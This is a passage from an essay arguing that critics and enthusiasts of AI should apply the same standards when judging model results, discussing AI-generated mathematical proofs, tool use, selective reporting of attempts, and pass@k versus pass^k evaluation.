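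Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the objections to look weaker over time. In his response in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that ideas of understanding have changed before, and that no individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups. He suggests that a community of mathematicians may be able to interpret AI proofs as it has interpreted long human ones. He may be right, but it is not yet clear how well people can do this for a 250,000-page proof.

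### Applying the test to enthusiasts

Enthusiasts often attribute a whole system's result to the model. After the Riemann proof, according to Marcus, many people on social media seemed to think AI had solved the problem alone. Anyone who gives Claude all the credit for that proof should also blame it for any approach that would have failed without Alpöge's guidance. Anyone who cites o1-ioi's olympiad score with 10,000 submissions as the model's ability should be willing to judge a human contestant by a score with 10,000 submissions too.

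The same double standard can arise with tools. Enthusiasts can fairly object that a Towers of Hanoi test without code is artificial, because the products people use can run code. But if they want to judge the model with its tools, they should also count its mistakes, including those it makes because it failed to use a tool. Marcus should be consistent too. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he cited the Hanoi failures again as a vindication of the original test, but a failure without code is weak evidence of how well a model with code will do.

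In arguments over single examples, both sides pick the attempts that suit them. In his 2024 essay, Marcus describes a familiar pattern in which a critic posts a riddle that a chatbot gets wrong, enthusiasts try other prompts and models until some get it right, and critics then find a new variation that the models get wrong. In effect, the enthusiasts are using pass@k, with a person who knows the answer as the verifier, while the critics are using pass^k, since one failure is enough for them. If a model is right half the time and each side can choose from the same ten attempts, there is a 99.8% chance that both will find the example they want.

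A consistent enthusiast would publish a model's failures along with its successes. Leech and colleagues come close to this in their summary of OpenAI's October release. They suggest that it may have been the biggest single day in the history of mathematics, and a few lines later they give the number of problems the model tried. Anyone who credits the model with results on 372 problems should also mention the other 3,628 or so that it tried.
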